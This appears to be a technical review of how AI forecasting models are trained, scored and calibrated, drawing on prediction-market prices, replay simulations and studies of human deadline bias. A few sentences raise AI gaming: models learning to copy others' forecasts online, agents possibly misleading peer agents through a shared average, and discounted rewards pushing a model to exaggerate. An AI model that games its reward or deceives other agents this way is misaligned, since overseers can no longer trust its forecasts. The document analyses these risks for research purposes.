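Levy trained small Qwen models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Each model read a short AI-written news summary and earned a higher reward for a forecast closer to the current price, as measured by the forecast's expected log score if that price were the true probability. The trained models averaged between −0.42 and −0.31, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. This shows that they learned to predict prices, though not that they predicted events better.

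Training on prices worked much better for Levy than training on outcomes, which had left the models answering 50% to everything. One possible reason is that prices are less noisy. But prices also avoid the distortion from dividing by the standard deviation, because a price target is the same whether the answer is Yes or No. In the earlier comparison of 30% and 20%, a target of 30% gives the correct forecast an advantage of +1 every time. Levy's experiments kept the division, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from noise.

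The same researcher later switched back to real outcomes, after building search tools that return only information from before the forecast date. Training on prices had quickly improved forecasts on heavily traded questions, but the gains carried over poorly to other kinds of question. The suggested explanation is that popular questions attract so much online commentary that a model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of making its own. A larger model trained on outcomes then beat leading commercial models on 100 Metaculus questions from spring 2026. The tools and the base model had also changed, so the switch to outcomes may not fully explain this result.

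Trainers can also combine the two. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this because a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. Suppose the target is a blend, λm + (1 − λ)x, where m is the price, x is the outcome and λ is the weight on the price. If the true chance is p, the best report under a Brier reward is

λm + (1 − λ)p

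If the two targets have equal weight, the price is 8% and the true chance is 4%, the model learns to predict 6%. The bias and the standard deviation of the noise are each half what they would be with a single target.

Other combinations can remove the incentive to improve on the market. The same paper describes a scheme that counts a forecast as correct if it is within 15 points of the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price is 60%, the correct range is 60% to 75% after a Yes and 45% to 60% after a No. A right-or-wrong reward based on this scheme would favor copying the price, since 60% is correct after either outcome.

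The best weight probably depends on how long the market has been open. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on 150 markets at Kalshi, a US exchange. Just after the markets opened, four of the ten models had better Brier scores than the price. Just before the markets closed, every model's score was at least 73% worse than the price's. These figures are given without margins of error, but they suggest that training on early prices could hold back a good model, while training on late prices could still improve it a lot.

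A price from a week later is another possible target. If prices are unbiased, next week's price equals, on average, the correct probability today. In the 90-day example, the forecast a week after opening has a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.46 for the outcome. Nearly all the remaining noise comes from the 2.7% chance that the event happens that week. The later price also reflects a week of news that today's price lacks.

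### Which of the crowd's errors a model copies

A model trained on prices can learn any error in them that follows a pattern. For example, Hoga and Lehmann found that human forecasts on deadline questions are too high, and the model can learn to add the same error when a question includes wording such as "before 1 March". If a price is too high for reasons unrelated to anything in the model's input, the model can't predict the error, and such errors average out over many questions.

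Dai and colleagues tested this by altering the human forecasts in the training data. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Change to the human forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.036 |
| Half replaced with random numbers | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| All moved halfway towards 50% | 0.157 | 0.174 |
| All raised by 10 points | 0.137 | 0.109 |
| All lowered by 10 points | 0.125 | 0.030 |
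| Human forecasts left out | 0.127 | 0.030 |

Raising the crowd's forecasts by ten points produced a calibration error of about the same size, even though the calibrator was also trained on real outcomes. Including outcomes in the training data therefore doesn't automatically cancel a crowd's bias. Lowering the forecasts did no harm, but this may only be because so many test questions resolved No.

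Discrimination hardly changed when the crowd was ten points too high (0.739, compared with 0.744), so the calibrator could still rank the questions by likelihood. This bias is relatively easy to correct afterwards. If a model learns to estimate 8% when the true chance is 4%, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 96 independent questions. A trainer could use prices to train the model to rank questions, and a smaller set of outcomes to measure and remove the bias.

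Price errors can also change with time. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that the calibration of sports prediction markets gets much worse near expiry. In the last stretch, ice hockey contracts priced at 40 cents almost never won, perhaps because trades lagged behind play. A model trained on those prices would learn to give 40% to teams with almost no chance of winning.

### Corrections after training

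Platt scaling is usually a straight-line adjustment to the log odds:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and a negative b lowers them all. Fitting a and b requires resolved questions, but the correction doesn't change the model.

Platt scaling helps most when the model hasn't been trained to give probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that it improved the Brier scores of four models without such training by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three models with it by only 0.001 to 0.007. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro and small gains for Kimi K2.5, a weaker model. Dai and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the *Future-as-Label* model (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which had been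 trained on outcomes, and its Brier score went from 0.137 to 0.138.

Choosing a and b in advance is risky. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed version with a = √3 and b = 0, on the theory that language models hedge towards 50%. The Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. On a deadline question, that formula would turn an honest forecast of 30% into 19%, and one of 4% into 0.4%.

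Fitted corrections can also fail when the questions change. Dai and colleagues applied corrections fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions to 3,208 Kalshi questions. Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251, and isotonic regression worsened it to 0.244. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which also reads the question, improved it to 0.228.

Even on familiar questions, a correction that ignores the time left can't fix how a model's forecasts change over time. Suppose a model says 30% throughout the 90-day example. If we pool its forecasts on the questions still open with 90, 45 and 10 days left, 18% of them are for questions that resolve Yes. Platt scaling would therefore turn 30% into 18% on all three dates. The pooled forecasts would look calibrated, but the correct probabilities are 30%, 16.3% and 3.9%.

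A better correction for this model would multiply its odds by the fraction of the period that remains. A 30% forecast would become 17.6% with 45 days left, 4.5% with ten and 0.5% with one, all close to the right answers. A model that already lowers its forecasts would need a smaller adjustment, which the trainer could fit from outcomes.

In *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko found that correcting short-range rain forecasts according to how far ahead they looked improved their calibration without making them less useful. For models that forecast numerical series, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) fitted isotonic regression on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on later ones, measuring calibration separately at each horizon. Calibration on the later forecasts improved for 62% of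 model-dataset combinations, with the largest gains where it had been worst.

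## Replay experiments in which agents update every day

How much correction a model needs depends on how it revises its forecasts over time. To study these revisions, researchers replay past news in order and let a model change its forecasts as the simulated days pass. The models work as agents, searching, reading files and keeping notes over many steps before answering.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses 330 questions made from Al Jazeera articles. The questions resolved between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the models' training data ended. The simulation opens on 24 December 2025 with every question visible. An agent can search about 7.1 million older news articles, and another 244,000 are added as the days pass. The agent chooses which questions to forecast and when to revise its forecasts, then moves the simulation to the next day. When a question resolves, the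 agent sees the answer and its own score.

The questions are free-form, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The agent has to come up with its own answers and can give up to five, each with a probability. The probabilities may add up to less than 100%, which leaves room for answers it didn't come up with.

### A score where saying nothing earns zero

Goel and colleagues score each forecast with what they call a Brier skill score:

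BSS = 1 − Σ (p(o) − x(o))²

The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct one if the agent missed it. Here p(o) is the probability given to answer o, and x(o) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. Certainty in the right answer scores 1, certainty in a wrong one scores −1, and naming nothing scores 0. In their example, an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55% chance of winning the Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. Seattle wins, and the score is

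1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725

They prove that the score is proper. If the true probabilities of the named answers are π(o), the expected score is

Σ π(o)² − Σ (p(o) − π(o))²

and it is highest when every p equals π. The second term is then zero and the first can't be negative, so an agent that reports accurate probabilities never has an expected score below zero, however little it knows. A clearly negative average over many questions is therefore a sign of bad probabilities, and ignorance alone doesn't excuse it.

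### Dividing by the days a question was open

The agents' instructions tell them to maximize a time-weighted version:

TW = 100 × Σ over questions [(1/T) × Σ over days BSS]

T is the number of days the question was open, and days before the agent's first forecast score 0. Sempere and Lawsen showed that dividing by T in this way is improper when the time a question stays open depends on its answer.

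In FutureSim it does no harm, because the file listing the questions also gives each one's resolution date, T. For an agent that reads the file at the start, every possible answer therefore carries the same weight, and the best report each day is the honest one.

But the resolution date also gives agents a warning that someone forecasting a coup or a resignation in real time would not have, because Goel and colleagues moved each date to the earliest day on which public evidence settled the answer. For the Nepal question that was 6 March, so an agent reading the file in December learns that no deadlock will delay the answer past that day. In its own version of the software, the team also instructs agents to check questions resolving the next day first.

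On a deadline question, the resolution date would usually give away the answer. If the deadline is day 90 and the file lists day 40 as the resolution date, the event almost certainly happens on day 40. Hiding the resolution date while still dividing by T would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. A replay with deadline questions should show agents only the scheduled deadline and divide by the planned number of days.

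The published results mostly avoid this issue because they use the accuracy and plain Brier skill score of the forecast in place when each question resolved.

### Who updated, and what it gained them

Goel and colleagues tested GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They ran each model in its usual harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, and then in the researchers' own improved harness. For 229 of the 330 questions, none of the four best models got the right answer, even in the improved harness.

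In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and then kept moving to the next day, barely updating them, so the team added prompts encouraging revision. Qwen still forecast only 36.7% of the questions. GLM forecast all of them but revised least. In their usual harnesses, the DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models finished with negative scores, which is worse than submitting nothing.

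GPT 5.5 was the best by a wide margin, and the team ran it under several conditions:

| What GPT 5.5 could do | Accuracy | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Revise daily as news arrived | 24.8% | Positive |
| Revise daily with no news after the opening day | 17.9% | Negative by the end |
| Forecast each question afresh, one day before it resolved | 31.2% | About the same as revising daily |
| Forecast one day before, after a single search | About half of 31.2% | Strongly negative |

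The gap between 24.8% and 31.2% amounts to about 21 questions. Goel and colleagues attribute it to inefficient updating, since both versions of the agent could have read the same articles by the end. Divided attention probably also contributed, because the daily agent handled hundreds of questions at once, while each fresh forecast had its own session.

The last column matters more for deadline questions. On a question about whether a ceasefire will be signed by March, "No" may be the likelier answer throughout, so a forecaster can improve only the probability. The fresh forecasts picked the right answer more often, but their probabilities did not score clearly better, so FutureSim gives no good reason to think that starting afresh would help on such questions.

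### Stuck on an earlier forecast

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues started every agent from the weakest model's opening forecasts. GPT 5.5, Claude and DeepSeek improved on them by similar amounts, GLM improved less and Qwen hardly improved at all. None brought its score back up to zero by the end of the simulation, although the agents could see their forecasts earning negative scores as questions resolved. An agent that deleted all the inherited forecasts on the first day would have scored higher than any of them.

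This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. But the experiment used the team's own harness, which has prompt instructions not to forecast a question again from scratch and to change a forecast only after finding specific new evidence. Some of the apparent anchoring may come from agents following these instructions. Running the experiment again without them would show how much.

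Notes can have a similar effect. The team saw models treat reasons from their earlier notes as established fact and then make overconfident mistakes. Still, all three models that the team tested without memory did worse, partly because weak search results swayed them more easily.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting with and without notes on a larger scale. It replayed 230 Polymarket events to 12 models at fixed dates, for a total of 797 event-date pairs. In one condition, a model began each date with no record of its earlier work. In another, it received a notebook with its previous assessment, evidence and open questions. The notebook improved the Brier score for six models and worsened it for six. It also cut the cost of forecasting by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models. If models were badly anchored to their earlier views, the notebook should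 have hurt most of them. The FutureSim agents inherited much worse forecasts, which may be why they had so much trouble.

*AlphaBet*, which Ye and colleagues trained in this environment, can also carry a notebook from one date to the next. But training rewards each date's forecast separately, so it doesn't reward writing a note that improves a later forecast.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measured individual revisions. They gave open models a Metaculus question, then the same question with a later date and a relevant news item, and compared the change with how far the human crowd's forecast had moved. Over 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, the models often revised their forecasts in the right direction, but by much too little. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and in one of the two measures the models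 stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which can't show a shift of two or three percentage points.

### Confidence in the wrong answers

Goel and colleagues also report that 27.4% of GPT 5.5's incorrect final forecasts gave the wrong top answer a probability of at least 50%, and 9.1% gave it at least 75%. They call this significant overconfidence.

Figures like these don't measure calibration, because that requires counting the right answers at each probability as well as the wrong ones. A forecaster who says 80% on 100 questions and is right on 80 is perfectly calibrated, but all 20 wrong answers had probabilities of at least 75%. Another who says 40% every time and is right on only 10 is badly overconfident, even though none of the 90 wrong answers reached 50%. Similarly, only 3.7% of GLM's wrong answers were above 50%, but that might just mean it rarely gave high probabilities.

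Combined with the accuracy figure, though, these numbers suggest that GPT 5.5 was overconfident. At 24.8% accuracy, it got about 82 questions right and 248 wrong. Around 23 of the wrong answers were given a probability of at least 75%, and another 45 were given between 50% and 75%. A calibrated forecaster would have at least three right answers for every wrong one in the higher range, or 69, and at least one for every wrong one in the lower range, or 45. That makes 114 right answers, but GPT 5.5 had only about 82 in total. Luck could explain part of the shortfall, but the comparison favors the model, since it places every forecast at the bottom of its range and assumes that no right answer was given less than 50%. The models with negative average scores were almost certainly overconfident too.

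The 50% figure would be useless on yes/no questions. The more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%, so every forecaster would score 100%.

The comparison with saying nothing also doesn't carry over. With probabilities for both Yes and No, the Brier skill score becomes 1 − 2(q − x)², so a forecast of 50% earns 0.5 without any knowledge, and a score above zero doesn't demonstrate skill.

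FutureSim's questions also have the weakness that something nearly always happens, as it did in the team's earlier training questions from news articles. DeepSeek often put probability on answers such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it. If an agent learned from those scores to stop predicting that nothing will happen, it would become worse at deadline questions.

### Three copies and a shared average

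Goel and colleagues also ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together. Each day, every copy could see the group's average forecast from the day before. The researchers told the copies in the prompt that each would earn a peer score, defined as its daily Brier skill score minus the average score of the others. The copies' forecasts converged over time, whereas those of copies running alone drifted apart.

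The researchers find this surprising because they expected the peer score to encourage distinct forecasts. That incentive is weaker than it seems because the peer score, like subtracting the median forecaster's score, doesn't change the best report on a given day. An agent that finds the average more convincing than its own forecast should therefore move towards it. The copies ran different searches, so the average may have reflected evidence that one of them had missed. Convergence alone doesn't show whether they were learning from each other or hedging. Overall, they performed about as well as copies working alone.

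However, each forecast makes up a third of an average that the other two agents read the next day, so an agent might gain later by misleading them now, much as Ban's expert gains by hiding a clue. The experiment wasn't designed to detect this.

### Updating within one forecast date

Murphy studied an agent that revises its forecast as it searches, with the calendar date held fixed. After each search, the agent rewrites a summary containing a probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. On 400 yes/no questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, Murphy compared this agent with one that kept its full search history but no summary. Murphy scored both with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better. The summary raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but not for GPT-5.4.

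Murphy calls the method Bayesian in style only, since the model just writes down a new number. Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were Yes, and again if it were No, and Murphy multiplied the odds by the ratio of the two ratings. Ratings of 8 and 4, with 0.5 added to each, give a multiplier of 8.5/4.5, or 1.9. Because successive searches often turn up the same evidence, Murphy shrank each update, and the best version kept about a third of it on the log scale. This reduces the multiplier in the example to 1.25, which moves a forecast from 50% to about 56%.

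On 80 questions, the explicit method's best Brier score was 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the model's own summaries and 0.136 for not updating at all. The explicit method did worse than the summaries even though Murphy chose the amount of shrinking using the same questions. This shows that crude ratings make poor likelihoods, but it isn't an argument against Bayes' rule itself.

One of Murphy's examples is a deadline question, whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. In one run the agent started at 50%, fell to 5% because renamings usually fail, and rose to 65% on learning of Trump's executive order. It stayed there through several more searches, then submitted 28%, reasoning that sites with static maps take one to three years to update. The site didn't change in time. The last drop came from considering how long such a change takes, which determines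 the hazard, and not from a new search result. The other four runs missed this, and the average of all five was 57%.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes another mistake about timing. An agent asked whether a price would reach $188 in a particular week found a high of $189.33 and gave a probability of 98%. It later found that only prices after the market's creation counted, and revised its forecast. Over 229 ForecastBench questions, one of the paper's trained agents improved its average Brier score from 0.200 to 0.160 during its research.

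### Time passing without news

These experiments don't show whether an agent lowers its forecast simply because a deadline is closer. The prompt in the FutureSim harness would discourage this, since it tells agents to skip questions with no new evidence. In the 90-day example, an agent that followed this instruction would still forecast 30% with ten days left, when the right forecast is 3.9%. Bosse and colleagues used a better prompt, which describes the case where 80% of the time has passed with no sign of the event and suggests that a 40% chance over a year might mean 10% over three months (a constant hazard gives 12%). Their models' forecasts were still too high on average.

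The closest thing to a direct test is a third condition in Ye and colleagues' *Forecast-Dojo*, in which models had no search tools and only the date changed. Their average Brier score stayed near 0.769 from the first third of an event to the last. With tools but no notebook, it improved from 0.670 to 0.606. Even a perfect forecaster's scores can stay nearly flat from a question's opening to its resolution, as in the 90-day example, so the flat average doesn't prove that models ignore the date. Also, only 40 of the 230 events were yes/no questions.

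Models fall behind markets late in a question's life, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found. This could happen because they fail to lower their forecasts or because they miss the latest news. Lee and colleagues ran their ten models with and without web search, and search helped every model most at the last checkpoint before the close. This suggests that missing news explains at least part of the gap.

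Research on insider trading offers a possible baseline for checking whether a model's forecasts fall too slowly. *ForesightFlow* (2026) and *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) compare Polymarket prices with the path that a constant hazard predicts, and treat any extra movement towards the outcome as a possible sign of leaked information. But *ForesightFlow* proposes estimating the hazard from questions that resolved Yes, which would make it far too high. In the 90-day example, the events that happen take 42 days on average. Using that as the average wait for all such events would put the chance over 90 days at 88% instead of 30%.

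*Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's revisions tend to favor what it already believed, which shouldn't happen if it weighs evidence properly. The paper applies this test to reasoning within a single answer. A test of updates across calendar dates would have to include questions that have already jumped to 100%. An honest forecaster's probabilities drift down on the questions that remain open, so testing only those would make the forecaster look biased.

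A simpler check needs no outcomes and no assumption about the hazard. On the opening day, ask the model for the chance that the event happens within 45 days and within 90 days. If it says 16.3% and 30%, then its forecast on day 45, with the event still to come, should be

(0.30 − 0.163) / (1 − 0.163) = 16.3%

The tester then moves the date to day 45, tells the model that the event hasn't happened, adds no other news, and asks again. An answer of 25% would mean the model lowers its forecasts too slowly by its own estimates. Yuan and colleagues could have run almost this test by adding a version of each question with the later date but no news item. In a full replay, the tester would also have to treat the lack of news as evidence, because 45 days without reported preparations may make the event less likely than the passage of time alone implies.

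## The human record on deadline and fixed-date questions

People also tend to forecast too high on deadline questions, and researchers use those forecasts both to judge AI forecasters and to train them. Hoga and Lehmann measured this bias on Metaculus and attribute it to impatience. If a question can resolve early only as Yes, someone who would rather have points now than next year has a reason to overstate the chance of Yes.

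### Why impatience favors Yes

In their example, Alice has already beaten Bob once in a best-of-three series, and the forecaster predicts whether she will win the series. She could win it in the second match or the third, but she can't lose it before the third. The forecaster receives a reward based on the Brier score as soon as the series ends.

Let m be the probability that the forecaster believes, and P₂ the chance that Alice wins the series in the second match. A reward after the second match is worth 1 + r times as much to the forecaster as the same reward after the third. The best report is then

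G = (m + P₂r) / (1 + P₂r)

If m is 30%, P₂ is 20% and r is 0.5, the best report is 0.40/1.10, or 36%. The weight again depends on the outcome, but here it comes from the forecaster's preferences rather than the platform's formula. Dividing by the planned number of days therefore doesn't help, because it fixes how many points each day is worth but not when the forecaster receives them. If the question were whether Bob will win the series, it could resolve early only as No, and the best report would be too low.

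Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a real-money Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a No share cost about 96 cents. A buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year. A Yes price of around 4 cents therefore didn't mean traders thought the chance was 4%.

Hoga and Lehmann also prove a theorem about forecasts of when an event will happen. Suppose a platform scores a forecaster's cumulative probability curve with the continuous ranked probability score and pays once the event happens or time runs out. An impatient forecaster's best curve is then never below the honest one, which makes the event look earlier and more likely to happen at all. For example, if an event is equally likely at any moment in a year, and a reward at the end of the year is worth 37% of one at the start,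 the best report gives a 62% chance that the event happens by midyear, while the honest forecast is 50%. As impatience grows without limit, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

### What 202 forecasters did

Hoga and Lehmann compared fixed-date questions with deadline questions that could resolve early only as Yes. They used 215,581 forecasts from 202 people, each of whom had forecast at least 40 questions of each type. When these people said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on deadline questions.

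The two types cover different subjects. Elections account for 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions but only 3% on deadline questions, while geopolitics accounts for 3.5% and 14.6%, respectively. This difference could make excessive optimism about technology, for example, look like impatience. Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels to estimate each question's chance of being a deadline question, then weighted each forecast by one divided by the estimated chance of its question's actual type. If 80% of the questions with certain labels have deadlines, a forecast on one of those counts 1.25 times and a forecast on a fixed-date question with the same labels counts five times. This gives the two types equal weight within that subject. However, some labels appear with only one type, and weighting can't correct for that.

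Different people may also choose different types of question, so Hoga and Lehmann fitted a calibration line for each forecaster and averaged the results. For a forecast G, the line gives the frequency of Yes as

β₀ + β₁G + β₂D + β₃DG

where D is 1 for a deadline question and 0 for a fixed-date question. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have β₁ equal to 1 and the other coefficients equal to 0.

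| Coefficient | All forecasts pooled | Each forecaster separately | Separately, with topics balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | −0.052 | −0.051 | −0.051 |
| β₁ | 1.056 | 1.067 | 1.067 |
| β₂ | −0.028 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| β₃ | −0.095 | −0.131 | −0.129 |

The negative β₃ means that, for the same forecast, events happen less often when the question has a deadline, and the gap widens as the forecast rises. Balancing the topics hardly changes this result. The bias was common among the forecasters, and those who forecast more often were not clearly better or worse.

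Its standard error is 0.012, but this assumes the 202 forecasters are independent, and they answered many of the same questions. One surprising ceasefire would shift many of their lines at once, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The bias also reverses, as expected, on another 197 questions that could resolve early only as No, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these were lower, relative to how often the events happened, than forecasts on fixed-date questions, though the pattern was less clear. When Hoga and Lehmann added these questions with D set to −1, β₃ was −0.113. Most of these questions concern sports competitions, so they are a narrow test.

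### Does impatience fit the size of the bias?

The table below uses the last column of coefficients to calculate the probability an average forecaster gives to events that happen with a given frequency. The final column shows the gap impatience would produce if it fully explained the gap at 30% and the same share of Yes answers came early at every probability.

| Frequency of Yes | Forecast, fixed date | Forecast, deadline | Gap in points | Gap from impatience |
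|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% | 6 | 4 |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% | 11 | 1 |

The impossible 100.4% comes from fitting a straight line, but the raw data show the same problem. Even when forecasters were almost certain, deadline events never happened more than 90% of the time. Impatience can't easily explain this, because the formula allows little exaggeration when the honest forecast is already high. A reward for Yes would have to be worth about 12 times as much as a reward for No to move a forecast from 89% to 99%, so something else must account for most of the gap at high probabilities.

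At 30%, the required impatience is smaller but still large. A reward for Yes would need to be worth 17% more than one for No. The median forecast horizon in the data was 118 days. If a Yes comes halfway through that period on average, the forecaster would have to discount later rewards at about 160% a year. At the mean horizon of 227 days, the rate would be about 65%.

Gebele and Matthes used Polymarket contracts with nearly certain outcomes to estimate average discount rates of only 3% to 7% a year. At 7%, impatience would raise a 30% forecast to 30.2% over 118 days, so ordinary financial discounting is far too weak to explain the Metaculus results. But these estimates reflect the most patient traders, and people may be much less patient about points and reputation than about money. Hoga and Lehmann also suspect that forecasters exaggerate less than their impatience would justify, because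 people want to be honest too.

### Other explanations

Part of the explanation may be that people forget to lower their forecasts as time passes. Sempere and Lawsen describe how the crowd's forecast becomes slow to change when forecasters copy it on many questions and then seldom update. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation on Metaculus, because Hoga and Lehmann got a β₃ of −0.124 when they kept only each person's first forecast on a question. A newcomer might still copy a crowd forecast that others had failed to update, so forecasts from the opening day would be a cleaner test.

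People may also expect too much change. Someone who overestimates how often leaders lose office will give too high a probability that a leader will resign by July and too low a probability that the leader will stay until July. This is the same reversal that impatience produces. Hoga and Lehmann argue that a bias in judgment is unlikely to reverse when a question asks about the opposite outcome. This is a good argument against explaining the reversal by a general preference for saying Yes, but it doesn't rule out an expectation of too much change.

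The timing of questions could matter too, because people may open them when tension is at its peak and forecasters may not allow for the tension fading. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) reports that in one group of Polymarket deadline markets that resolved Yes, the median event came within three days of the market's creation. That fits with people writing questions in response to breaking news, but a sample of only Yes resolutions can't show how often such news wasn't followed by the event.

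There is better evidence that the subject of a question matters. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on Manifold in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. These resolved Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. On the first day of trading, other users lowered prices on outside events towards the base rate but barely moved prices on personal goals. Markets on outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse, were not overpriced.

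Impatience alone doesn't predict these differences. It should raise the price of a relapse, which can happen early, and lower the price of a goal such as staying off social media for a month, which only failure can settle early. Chen and colleagues don't sort their markets by which answer can come early, but doing so would be a useful test.

The explanations make different predictions about a question on whether a leader will resign by July:

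| Explanation | Opening forecast that the leader will resign | Opening forecast that the leader will stay | Effect of paying all points in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Too high | Too low | Bias disappears |
| Forgetting to update | Unbiased | Unbiased | None |
| Expecting too much change | Too high | Too low | None |
| Favoring whatever the question names | Too high | Too high | None |

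An experiment could randomly assign forecasters to receive their points either when the event happens or at the deadline. If impatience causes the bias, only the group that can receive points early should exaggerate, and more so when the deadline is further away. Researchers could already check how the bias in the Metaculus data varies with the time to the scheduled deadline. Hoga and Lehmann left out time to the event, partly because they couldn't observe when each forecaster expected it, but the scheduled deadline is known in advance.

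### Four remedies

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four ways to deal with impatience:

1. **Increase later rewards to offset the discounting.** The platform would need to know how impatient each forecaster is.
2. **Ask whether the event will have happened by a certain date, and hold all rewards until then.** This removes the incentive from the formal score, but a forecaster may not care about a reward that is years away. An early success can also still bring immediate praise.
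3. **Offer no rewards.** This also removes a reason to put effort into forecasting, and it's hard to do completely, because people care about their reputations.
4. **Correct the forecasts afterwards.** This requires knowing exactly how people misreport.

They prefer holding rewards until the date because it is simple. But if the main cause is expecting too much change, only the correction would help, and it would have to be fitted to that error.

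### Market prices by time to deadline

Polymarket often lists the same event with several deadlines. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) call this a deadline ladder in *Whether Is Not When*. One ladder covered the timing of a US strike on Iran. On 14 January 2026, the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents, and it later resolved No. On 21 February, the contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, the one for 31 March cost 63 cents and the one for the end of the year cost 75 cents. The February contract had fallen to 7 cents by 27 February, the day before the strike.

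Fan and colleagues found that, a day before the first report, prices were at least 50% for only 56% of the geopolitical events they studied, compared with all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. These figures count only events that happened, so they don't show that the prices were wrong.

Another of their results is closer to a calibration test. They combined the prices in 282 ladders to calculate, for each day, the chance that the event would happen within the next week. When that chance was at least 50%, the event followed 44.5% of the time. If the prices had been calibrated, it would have followed at least half the time, so they were somewhat too high. But there were only about 200 such cases, many from the same conflicts, so the shortfall could be chance.

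Prices also contained little information about timing. Fan and colleagues compared them with a forecast that had the same total probability but spread it over the remaining days at a constant hazard. Prices beat that forecast by only 0.04 bits per day on each ladder, and the margin of error includes zero. Constant hazard is therefore a reasonable default for conflict questions when there is no specific evidence about timing.

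Other market studies mix deadline and fixed-date questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were too close to 50%. A week before a political market on Kalshi closed, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%, and by the same formula 10 cents would correspond to about 2%. Low prices were too high, as on Metaculus, but high prices were too low, the opposite of what Hoga and Lehmann found on deadline questions. Elections, which have fixed dates, may explain some of this difference.

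Impatience can also push market prices towards 50%. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modeled traders who earn no interest while their money is locked up until a fixed date. If a Yes contract costs 80 cents and traders want a 10% return for waiting, only people who believe the chance is above 88% will buy Yes, while people who believe it is below 78% will buy No. The wait deters more buyers than sellers, so the price falls. Prices from 1,787 markets fitted the model. They were reasonably accurate shortly before expiry but biased towards 50% further ahead. Impatience can therefore lower high prices on fixed-date questions while raising forecasts on deadline questions.

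Overconfidence shortly before resolution also occurs on questions with fixed dates. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on daily maximum temperatures. Long before settlement, unlikely outcomes were overpriced. In the last 1 to 12 hours, likely outcomes were overpriced by nearly ten times as much. An early payout can't explain that, because every contract on a given day settles at about the same time.

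The late errors in sports markets are harder to interpret. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* counts the final ten minutes back from the actual end of the game. If a losing ice hockey team ties the game late, the game goes to overtime, and earlier trades on that team can fall outside this window. Trades on teams that stayed behind and lost remain in it. This selection may partly explain why contracts at 40 cents or less almost never won.

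### What carries over to AI

None of these studies tested an AI forecaster, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A model doesn't inherently prefer earlier rewards, and a trainer using questions that have already resolved can give the rewards for a Yes on day 10 and a No on day 90 at the same time. But reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step between an action and its reward. Suppose each simulated day is a step and the reward arrives when the question resolves. In the 90-day example, a discount of 1% a day would then raise the opening forecast that maximizes expected reward from 30% to about 42%, while a discount of 0.1% a day would raise it to 31%. Giving all rewards at the scheduled deadline, or not discounting across simulated days, would remove this incentive to forecast too high.

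Such a discount might affect a model more than it affects people. Hoga and Lehmann think a wish to be honest limits how far people exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen point out that platforms only give people incentives, while reinforcement learning shapes a system's behavior directly. A model trained on the discounted reward might have little to keep it from exaggerating.

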